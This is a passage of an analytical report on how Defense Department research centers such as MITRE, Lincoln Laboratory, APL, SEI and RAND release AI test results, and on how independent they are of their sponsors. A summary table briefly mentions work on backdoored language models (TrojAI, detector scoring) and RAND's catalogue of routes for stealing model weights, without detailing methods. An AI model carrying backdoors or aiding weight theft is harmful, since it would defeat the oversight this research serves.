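Every new technical document from Department of Defense research programs needs a distribution statement, a marking that shows who may receive it. The department's *Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023) gives the choice of statement to the "controlling DoD office," normally the office that sponsored the work. The examples in the last column are invented, except for manuals under F, which the instruction mentions.

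| Statement | Who may receive the document | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Anyone | The method for blurring test pictures |
| B | Employees of federal executive agencies | Detection rates for the vendor's product |
| C | Those employees, and federal contractors who need it for their contracts | Weaknesses that a contractor has to fix |
| D | The Defense Department and its contractors | Export-controlled details for a related system |
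| E | The Defense Department's own personnel | The vendor's trade secrets |
| F | Only those the controlling office or a higher defense authority approves | A weapons manual |

The letters are not in order of how much they restrict access. A Treasury employee may read a document under B but not one under D, while a defense contractor may read one under D but not one under B. Research centers are contractors, so if the office chose B for MITRE's test of the launcher software, Lincoln Laboratory would need the office's permission to read it. F is the most restrictive, but offices may not use it for documents in the department's scientific and technical information program, which probably includes most of what a research center writes.

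For any statement from B to E, the office must give a reason from a fixed list. One reason covers weaknesses in military systems and critical infrastructure. Another, "test and evaluation," covers results that could give a product's manufacturer an unfair advantage or disadvantage, which leaves a lot of room for judgment. If a sound test shows that a company's detector misses launchers and the company loses sales, it has suffered a disadvantage, but it is hard to see why that would be unfair.

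The defaults favor restriction. A document that arrives at a defense information center without a distribution statement automatically gets Statement E. A restricted statement also stays in force after the government declassifies a document, until the controlling office changes it. However, the instruction does not authorize withholding unclassified evaluations of military equipment's performance unless another rule exempts them from release. It does not cover some NSA information, including cryptographic material, so a report on the NSA's benchmark might come under different rules.

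### Security review and the release number

If the office wants to publish the blurring method, other officials may also have to agree. The Department of Defense's *Security and Policy Review of DoD Information for Public Release* (2014), which the department still cited in amended form in late 2024, describes a security review for classified or controlled information, including individually harmless facts that would reveal a secret when combined. It also describes a policy review for conflicts with established government policies or programs.

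Sensitive or potentially controversial material goes to the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review, and the military services and defense agencies can clear much of the rest themselves. According to the Department of War's *Publication Security Review* (2021), the office's mandatory reviews include work by the defense industry. Contractors must also follow separate rules on classified information and controlled unclassified information (CUI).

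To submit a report to the central office, a center needs a government representative to sign the request form, because contractors may not sign it. By signing, the representative approves the release. A technical paper should arrive at least 15 working days before the authors need an answer. The reviewers can clear it, clear it with optional suggestions, clear it if the authors make certain changes, or refuse. The requester then has 60 days to appeal. A center would probably need its sponsor's support to appeal as well, since the sponsor has to sign the request.

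The August 2024 slides on MITRE's assurance lab went through a release process. Nearly every slide carries the words "Approved for public release. Distribution unlimited" and the number 24-01019-7. The slide on the hospital robot has a different number, 24-1018, so MITRE may have reused that slide from separately cleared material. The approval wording is close to Statement A, but the slides don't identify the office that approved them.

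The slides describe the lab's methods and equipment in some detail, including a language-model tool that helps purchasing staff analyze requests for information and the responses to them. They don't name a vendor or give an error rate for any of the three completed cases. The release number shows that someone approved the slides, but not whether anyone removed material first. Clearance is also little evidence of accuracy, because reviewers in the Defense Department's process aren't responsible for correcting factual errors.

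### Publishing over a sponsor's objection

Under the standard contract clause, a center may not publish if the contracting officer refuses. The clause exempts information that is already public and the results of "fundamental research." The second exemption applies only if the project involves no protected defense information and the contracting officer has determined in writing that the work is fundamental. A center that expects to publish therefore has to settle the matter with its sponsor before anyone knows whether the results will be embarrassing.

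The Department of Defense counts basic research as fundamental wherever a contractor does it, but applied research only if it takes place on a university campus. Even campus research loses that status in rare cases where it could reveal how a military system performs. A test of the launcher software would almost certainly fall outside the definition, because the FAR classes the testing of a potential new product as development, which is neither basic nor applied research. Lincoln Laboratory would also have trouble using the exception for its applied work, most of which takes place at an Air Force base. The laboratory's experiment on whether people can check a robot's rules would have had a better chance of qualifying, because it used an invented game and no military data.

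A sponsor's veto over publication is a contract term, so the parties can agree on something weaker. *Export Control Selected Troublesome Clauses*, a guide from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, reproduces a 1991 variant under which the contractor is "free to publish" once the government has had 30 days to review and comment. Whether the sponsor can block publication at any of the five centers depends on the wording of that center's contract.

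Universities have often run into the stricter version. COGR, an association of research universities, reported on a survey that found 105 proposed restrictions on publication in research awards, 47 of which were the standard defense clause. A university can turn down a single award over such a clause, but a defense FFRDC can hardly refuse work from its main sponsor.

The clause covers a particular contract and related programs, so it probably did not apply to work with other funding, such as RAND's gift-funded report on model weights or the language models that APL trained with its own money.

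### How far the Freedom of Information Act reaches

An outsider could ask the intelligence office for the launcher report under the Freedom of Information Act, the law Protect Democracy used to seek the frontier-testing framework. The office could not refuse on the basis of the distribution statement alone and would have to rely on one of the act's exemptions.

The center's own files are much harder to get, because the act covers "agency records" and a research center is not an agency. The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), about a study of diabetes treatments. A private group of physicians and scientists, funded by about $15 million in federal grants, had followed more than 1,000 patients and reported that one drug increased the risk of death from heart disease. The government used the published findings when it proposed a warning label. Doctors who doubted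 the findings asked the government for the raw data, which the researchers had kept.

The court ruled against the doctors by seven votes to two. The government had paid for the study, relied on its conclusions and had a right to take the data, but the act applies to a record only if an agency has created or obtained it. The Food and Drug Administration had copied a small sample of the data during an audit, and the doctors were able to get that sample.

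By this reasoning, the report that the center delivers to the intelligence office becomes an agency record, while test logs that never leave the center's computers probably do not. An FFRDC must disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, but under *Forsham* the sponsor's right to see the logs would not make them agency records. An outsider might therefore get the center's conclusion without the data needed to check it, which was also the diabetes doctors' complaint.

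The case involved a grant, and a contract can give an agency more control over data, but FOIA Wiki's *Major Supreme Court FOIA Cases* treats the ruling as applying to contractors too. In 2007 Congress extended FOIA to records that a contractor manages for an agency, but a center's own working notes don't obviously fit that description.

### A smaller library

An outsider has to know that a report exists before requesting it. The Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC), which dates from 1945, is the department's central library of research reports and keeps the permanent record of how controlling offices have classified and restricted them.

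On August 4, 2025, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, ordered DTIC to shrink to 40 civilian positions. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Rationalization and Transformation of the Defense Technical Information Center* (2025), he also ordered a review of DTIC's contractors and an "AI-first" overhaul, and projected savings of more than $25 million a year. A defense official said DTIC had 154 employees before the cuts, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump administration shrinks Defense Technical Information Center staff from 154 to 40* (2025). The cut from 154 is 74%, but The Washington Times (2025) reported nearly 80% because it started from the 193 employees DTIC had in September 2024.

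The memo did not mention ending public access, and at the time DTIC still offered its unclassified products to the public. Access later became more restricted, and the American Historical Association wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees to protest limits on public use of DTIC's online database. The limits came after the staff cuts, but the cuts did not necessarily cause them.

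Limits on the database mainly hurt people looking for reports they have never heard of, since reports on the centers' own websites stay there. The department asks authors to write titles and abstracts for the widest possible audience, even when the report itself is restricted, so that others can learn of the work. This helps outsiders only if they can search the titles.

A second public source shrank in 2026, when the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office independently reviews new weapons, removed all the office's public reports from its website, according to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected, saying the annual reports helped get critical faults fixed before they harmed service members. The office had already lost about two thirds of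 its civilian staff in 2025. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has posted copies of the annual reports. The reports were one of the few places where the public could read findings about particular weapons, though the five centers did not produce them.

### What the five centers have made public

The table gives examples of each center's public work on AI. It is not a full inventory, so a center with a dash may still have published work of that kind.

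| Center | Methods | Tools | Catalogues | Policy studies | Results on named systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Four-step assurance process; OCCULT | AI Incident Sharing, with reports for members only | ATLAS | Survey of AI assurance frameworks | OCCULT scores for DeepSeek-R1 and other models |
| Lincoln Laboratory | Experiment on checking robots' rules | MAITE | — | — | NorthPole flight test, without error rates |
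| APL | Analysis of how to score backdoor detectors | Code for training language models | TrojAI model collection, with NIST and others | — | Scores for TrojAI detectors |
| SEI | Guidebook on autonomous weapons; advice on testing language models | VINCE; FLARE-AI, with others | Vulnerability notes | — | Flaws in named products, such as Hugging Face's library |
| RAND | Five security levels for model weights | — | 38 routes for stealing weights | Studies of biological attacks and hacking | — |

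All five centers have published methods, and four have published results that name what was tested, but none of these publications gives an error rate for an AI system that a federal agency uses in its work. The NorthPole flight comes closest. The MITRE and TrojAI scores are for publicly available models and competition entries.

On this evidence, the centers publish results on fielded government systems less often than any other kind. SEI's vulnerability notes are a partial exception, because an agency may well use the software they cover. The public record may not reflect how the centers spend their time, since outsiders cannot count the classified reports.

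### How selective release can mislead

In a hypothetical year, the centers test 20 systems and find serious faults in eight. The sponsors release 10 of the 12 clean reports and one of the eight that found faults. The public sees 11 reports, only one of which describes a serious fault, and could reasonably conclude that about 9% of the systems have serious faults, when the true rate is 40%. No source shows the real numbers.

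Release decisions could give the public a false picture even if officials decided every case correctly and every released report was completely accurate. A report on a faulty system contains a lot of information about weaknesses, which is an accepted reason to withhold it, while a clean report contains much less. A sponsor may also have a worse motive for withholding a bad result, since it can embarrass the people who chose the system. There is no public evidence that this motive has led a sponsor to suppress AI results from any of the five centers, but such a decision would be hard to detect because the sponsor controls release.

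The security case for withholding an individual report is often strong. An enemy who learned how badly blur affects the launcher detector would know to move launchers in haze. A public software project can sometimes publish a repair within days, but a military office may need months to retrain a detector, test it again and install it on a classified network. An enemy could exploit the published weakness during that time. Companies might also refuse to let the centers test their products if bad results became public, and the government would then know less about those products.

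An office can publish a withheld document later, but it can't undo a mistaken release. That is a good reason for caution while the weakness described in the document exists, but there is less reason for it once someone has fixed the weakness or retired the system. The Department of Defense requires each controlling office to have a procedure for reviewing restricted documents and widening access to them when conditions allow.

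The security argument is also much weaker for totals than for details. If the sponsors in the example announced only that they had run 20 tests, readers would know that nine reports were missing and that the true fault rate was between 5% and 50%. If the sponsors added that eight tests had found serious faults, readers would know the true rate but not which systems were faulty. An office with only two systems could not safely publish these totals, but a large department could combine figures from many offices. Congress could then ask for the individual reports, because the department is not allowed to use distribution statements to withhold information from Congress.

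## How independent the centers are of their sponsors

When a sponsor blocks a report, the public can't read it, but the sponsor still learns what the testers found. If a center softened its findings to please a sponsor, neither the sponsor nor the public would learn the truth. The center could do this without lying, by choosing easy test images or describing a serious fault as an area for improvement.

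### Four things "independent" can mean

Suppose a center finds that the launcher software misses a third of the launchers in hazy pictures, and the head of the intelligence office has already told Congress that the software works. Whether the center reports this plainly may depend on four kinds of independence:

- *Free of developers' money.* The center takes no fees or gifts from the company that made the software, or from its rivals.
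- *Free of a stake in later contracts.* The center will not profit from its own verdict, for instance by building a replacement.
- *Free to reach unwelcome findings.* The office cannot make the testers change their conclusion.
- *Able to survive the sponsor's displeasure.* If the office stops sending work, the center has enough other income to keep its staff.

A center can have one kind of independence and lack another. Lincoln Laboratory gets nearly all its money from the Defense Department, so little of it can come from AI companies, but the laboratory depends heavily on one customer.

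The acquisition rules deal mainly with the first two kinds, by banning conflicts of interest and competition with companies. Congress has worried about the same problems. According to Gallo, the defense act for fiscal year 2016 required the Defense Department to review whether its technical advisers, including FFRDCs and UARCs, gained unfair advantages from work they received without competition.

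The rules are much less detailed on the other two. They require objectivity and independence but set out no procedure for a center to follow when its sponsor wants a different answer. They rely on long relationships to keep centers objective, yet the sponsor decides whether to renew the contract and how much work to order in the meantime.

### How the Institute for Defense Analyses lost its test work

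In 2025, a sponsor quickly stopped ordering work from the Systems and Analyses Center, one of three FFRDCs that the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) runs. The center's primary sponsor is the Office of the Secretary of Defense, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a different IDA center, which the NSA sponsors, as an assessor of frontier models.

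That center supported the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Operational tests show how a weapon performs when ordinary troops use it under realistic combat conditions. The military services carry out most of the testing, while the director's office approves test plans for major programs and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress. IDA supplied the office with experts and stored its raw test data.

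On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended all its contractor support. Published counts of its civilian staff before the cut range from 82, which a defense official gave DefenseScoop, to 126, which the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) took from a government audit. The higher counts probably include vacant posts.

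Six days later, IDA's president, Norton Schwartz, received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office. In a letter to staff quoted in CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*, he called the outcome "devastating" and warned that IDA could not keep its current staffing. IDA had thought such a cut unlikely. By the end of that week, it had decided to cut staff but had not yet dismissed anyone.

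The order cut between 100 and 200 contract staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Not all of them worked for IDA, because the office also paid MITRE, the company CACI, and universities including MIT. An undated IDA fact sheet lists about 1,200 staff, not counting part-time and on-call experts. Even if all 200 had worked for IDA, they would have been only about a sixth of its staff. But few organizations can lose that share of their work in a week without layoffs.

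### Was the cut retaliation?

Hegseth's memo gave efficiency as the reason. It cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and projected savings of more than $300 million a year, from a budget of roughly $377 million. Hegseth also said the change would let the services move faster.

Some people outside the administration saw a case for a smaller office. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had grown over the years and that "scaling it back might make some sense." He also thought its work was valuable and its contract engineers were talented, so he was not endorsing an 80% budget cut.

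Critics suspected another reason for the cut, the office's decision in late April 2025 to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense system. In *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*, Bertrand reports that several officials said the cut came soon after this decision, and that one believed the administration feared what independent tests would find. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said the move "appears retaliatory." The Pentagon's chief spokesman replied that it had "nothing to do with Golden Dome."

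Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025) gave a more complicated account. Its unnamed sources described pressure for quick successes and long-standing friction between the office and the military services, and called the Golden Dome decision the final provocation.

The department refused to give Congress the internal review, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). On August 5, 2025, it told Warren that the office oversaw 251 programs. Two days later, the office posted a list that omitted 94 of them, including several missile-warning programs that could become part of Golden Dome. The omissions do not prove a motive, because a much smaller staff would have had to drop some programs anyway.

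The timing and the officials' accounts make it plausible that Golden Dome contributed to the cut. But the accounts are anonymous, the two news organizations may have spoken to some of the same people, and no public document confirms or rules out the connection.

The evidence that anyone was punishing IDA is much weaker. The memo ended support from every contractor, whatever each had found, and no official in either account mentioned an IDA report that had angered the department. IDA seems to have lost the work because of who its customer was.

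The test office had stronger formal protection than any FFRDC, because Congress created it by law in 1983 and its director reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. It still lost most of its staff within weeks of a decision that senior officials disliked, and the research center that supported it lost all its work for the office. Other centers could reasonably conclude that helping a customer ask awkward questions is risky.

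### What happened to the tests

A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit, found that the cuts had left the testing office less able to oversee tests. Some of the remaining staff had to cover types of weapon they knew little about. They told auditors this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months because the stoppage cut off access to IDA's collection.

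Former officials in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) disagreed about how much the staff cut mattered. Some expected the office to give worse second opinions but thought safety might not suffer, because the services would still test their own weapons. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Biden, worried that a service's testers might lack the influence to get a fault fixed.

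The effect on AI is harder to establish. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), both former directors of the office, argued in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* that the department was losing human testers before it had reliable automated tools to replace them. They also expected commanders to distrust inadequately tested AI, which would slow its adoption. Steckler (2026) similarly argued in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that the supply of human evaluators limits how fast the military can approve autonomous drones. LaPlante expected the need for expert testers to grow as weapons used more AI.

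These predictions are sensible but are not evidence that the cut stopped or weakened a particular AI test. CBS News could not find out which programs IDA had been working on. The office must oversee programs that cost more than $525 million to develop or $3 billion to buy, in 2020 dollars, and much AI software costs far less. The launcher software in the opening example would probably not have been on the office's oversight list even before the cut.

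Congress and the department have since reversed part of the damage:

- The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to request enough money for the office, including for contracts with FFRDCs. In August 2026, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that the department was not meeting this requirement.
- By January 2026 the office had 45 civilian posts, up from 30 the previous June but still about half the 89 it had in May 2025, according to GAO's table of posts.
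- The office still produced its yearly report to Congress. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), its acting head wrote that it had "continued its mission."
- IDA seems to have regained some of the work. GAO's June 2026 audit describes IDA's center, in the present tense, as providing analysis to the office, and suggests that Congress consider whether the department needs its own collection of test data.

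Public access got worse over the same period. The office took its past reports off its public website in 2026, and they are now available only to people with a Defense Department access card, according to Terrill. An official said the reason was that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into profiles of US military weaknesses. This worry is reasonable, since many small facts can together reveal a sensitive one, but it is less convincing for reports that had been public for years, because an adversary could easily have kept copies.

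### MITRE's cancelled contracts and layoffs

On April 2, 2025, MITRE, which had about 10,000 employees, notified Virginia that it would lay off 442 people in McLean. Since late January, federal agencies had cancelled 11 of its contracts. The customers included the Internal Revenue Service, the Social Security Administration, and parts of Homeland Security and Health and Human Services. In *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees*, JoJack (2025) reports that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting group, valued the contracts at $28.5 million, but notes that reporters had found many errors in DOGE's figures.

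The cancelled contracts probably don't explain all of the layoffs. If the $28.5 million were all one year's spending, it would come to about $64,000 per person laid off, less than it costs to employ most engineers. The total is also only about 1% of what MITRE's six centers spend in a year.

MITRE's chief executive, Mark Peters, gave a different explanation in Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold*. He said MITRE had drifted into consulting over the years and that he had already begun moving it back toward running its research centers and doing "hard engineering." DOGE's cancellations sped this up. Some layoffs were in areas where no agency had yet cancelled a contract but MITRE expected work to shrink.

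Peters had a reason to describe the layoffs this way, since he could hardly criticize the government that supplies most of MITRE's work. But his account fits the numbers better than the cancellations alone do. It also supports an old complaint that FFRDCs take on work ordinary companies could do.

The agencies were cutting contracts widely, and nothing suggests that they were punishing MITRE for a finding. Twelve other contractors reported layoffs in Virginia and Maryland at around the same time, and consulting firms such as Deloitte lost many more contracts. Neither Nextgov nor JoJack mentions a disputed report or an AI test. The Air Force and NIST both gave MITRE more work later that year.

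### The end of the JASON contract

In spring 2019, the Pentagon's research office ended the MITRE-managed contract that paid for studies by JASON, a different group of advisers. The office said it no longer needed as many studies. JASON is made up mostly of academic scientists and has advised the government on technical questions, many of them secret, since 1960.

JASON had a reputation for blunt reports, so the decision raised suspicions. No public evidence ties it to a particular report, and a department may simply want fewer studies. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons and already used JASON's advice, then arranged its own contract so that the group could continue.

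Most of JASON's members also had university jobs, so the end of the contract did not threaten their livelihoods. A tester at a research center such as IDA or MITRE may risk their salary by giving unwelcome advice.

### What the auditors checked

Auditors have looked at the research centers several times, mostly for conflicts of interest and poor management. Gallo summarizes three audits by GAO.

In 2019, GAO examined the Defense Department's five study and analysis centers, three of which RAND runs. It found that their conflict-of-interest policies and practices met the acquisition rules and the department's guidance. This is good evidence about the first two kinds of independence at those centers. The review does not cover RAND's gift-funded work, which caused the political dispute in 2023, or the defense centers at MITRE, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, which are not study and analysis centers.

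In 2022, GAO found that the Pentagon office in charge of FFRDC policy did not have yearly access to information about how well the department's centers were performing. GAO wanted the office to have this information mainly so it could find duplicated work and move money to where the department needed it. Access would also help protect the centers' independence, because someone other than the sponsor could notice if a center's ratings fell right after it delivered bad news.

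The 2024 audit examined the Department of Homeland Security, which sponsors centers at MITRE and RAND. The department's process for coordinating research did not necessarily include every project at its centers, so some projects might overlap. The office that manages the centers also relied on incomplete customer surveys and did not fully analyze the written comments.

Customer surveys are a risky way to judge a tester even when every customer responds. Suppose ten offices rate a center from 1 to 5. Eight got good news and give it a 5, while two learned that their software had failed and give it a 2, for an average of 4.4. A center that had told all ten what they wanted to hear might have scored 5. Written comments could show whether the two unhappy offices had found errors in the work or just disliked the result.

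The Defense Department published its own review of its laboratories, FFRDCs and UARCs in June 2026, after a 90-day study. *OUSW(R&E) Publishes Findings, Recommendations on DOW R&D Reform* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the reviewers praised the staff but found that the organizations worked in isolation and that the department lacked consistent reporting across them. GAO had made similar findings four years earlier. *The Pentagon’s research infrastructure is ‘deteriorating,’ study finds* (Peck, 2026) reported that the reviewers visited 30 sites, about a third of the total, and also found that buildings and equipment were deteriorating.

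As Gallo, Bennet and Peck describe them, none of these four reviews examined whether a sponsor had pressed a center to change a finding. An auditor with the right clearances could check this by comparing draft reports with final ones and asking staff in confidence why any conclusions had changed.

More supervision has drawbacks too. Three think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, argued in a 2013 report cited by Gallo that Energy Department officials approved and double-checked decisions that the department's laboratories should make themselves. A sponsor that approves every step also has more chances to steer the result.

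The Defense Department's lighter central oversight of UARCs probably gives APL more freedom to choose its methods. But it also means fewer people outside the Navy would notice a conflict of interest there.

### Do long contracts, several sponsors and reputation protect candor?

Defenders of the model can point to three protections. A center with a long contract doesn't need to worry about finding its next job, one with several sponsors can risk displeasing one of them, and experts who value their reputations won't sign a misleading report.

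IDA's contract did little to protect it from cancellations. GovConWire reported that the agreement to support the defense secretary's office and other parts of the department, including with test and evaluation, was worth up to $1.42 billion and ran to June 2029. The cancelled tasks probably came under that agreement, which still had four years left. Under this type of contract, the government orders work as needed, and the stated value is a maximum. Lincoln Laboratory's contract lasts until at least 2030, but agencies still decide project by project what to send it.

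Having several sponsors is better protection. JASON survived because another agency wanted its advice, and IDA still had customers elsewhere in the Pentagon, including a separate office that oversees tests during development. This works only if the sponsors decide separately. Suppose a center has ten sponsors of equal size, each with a 5% chance of cancelling its work in a given year. If they decide separately, the chance that at least half of them cancel in the same year is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten follow the same White House order, the chance is 5%. MITRE's experience in 2025 was closer to the second case, since agencies with little else in common cancelled its contracts within about two months.

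Concern for their reputation probably keeps most experts from writing something they know to be false. It has less effect on small choices, such as which weather to test in, because outsiders rarely get to read the full report and judge those choices. A good reputation can also win political support. Kendall said that Congress saw the test office and its experts as an "honest broker," and Congress later required money for the office's research-center contracts, though IDA had already lost the work by then.

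Together, these protections should be enough when one official is annoyed by one report, but they are much weaker against a sudden decision by a cabinet secretary or the White House. A contract term that guarantees the money to finish any test already under way would be a modest improvement. A sponsor could still decline to order another test, but it could not stop a current one because the early results looked bad.

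### Rating the five centers

The ratings below are judgments from public evidence, and evidence from secret work might change them. "Good" means the rules or the center's finances give real protection, "mixed" means the protection has a significant gap, and "weak" means there is little protection. No center is rated "good" on unwelcome findings, because none has published a damaging test result on an AI system that its sponsor uses.

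| Center | Free of developers' money | Free of a stake in later contracts | Free to reach unwelcome findings | Able to survive the sponsor's displeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Mixed: its FFRDCs face strict limits, but companies fund another MITRE research group | Mixed: its FFRDCs may not compete with companies, but its NIST centers promote AI tools | Mixed: it has published gaps in its own assurance methods | Mixed: it has many sponsors, but several cancelled work at once in 2025 |
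| Lincoln Laboratory | Good: 94% of its funding comes from the Defense Department | Mixed: it builds prototypes and may seek some technology contracts | Mixed: its experiment undercut a common claim about checking robots' rules | Weak: it depends on one department for nearly all its work |
| APL | Unclear: it may take private contracts, and federal figures don't show them | Weak: it may compete for contracts and is developing its own language models for government | Mixed: the TrojAI report, which its staff co-wrote, admitted that removing backdoors remains unsolved | Mixed: NASA supplies a third of its federal money |
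| SEI | Mixed: it wrote a paper with OpenAI, and it is unclear whether OpenAI paid | Mixed: it may seek some technology contracts | Mixed: it publishes flaws in companies' products, but not in secret defense systems | Weak: the Defense Department is its main sponsor, though Homeland Security pays for its flaw database |
| RAND | Mixed: a major donor had personal ties to Anthropic and OpenAI | Good: it mostly sells analysis, and GAO found its defense centers' conflict policies in order | Mixed: it reported that chatbots gave no measurable help in planning biological attacks, despite donors' concern about AI risk | Mixed: gifts reached 17% of revenue in 2025, but federal agencies still supply most of its contract money |
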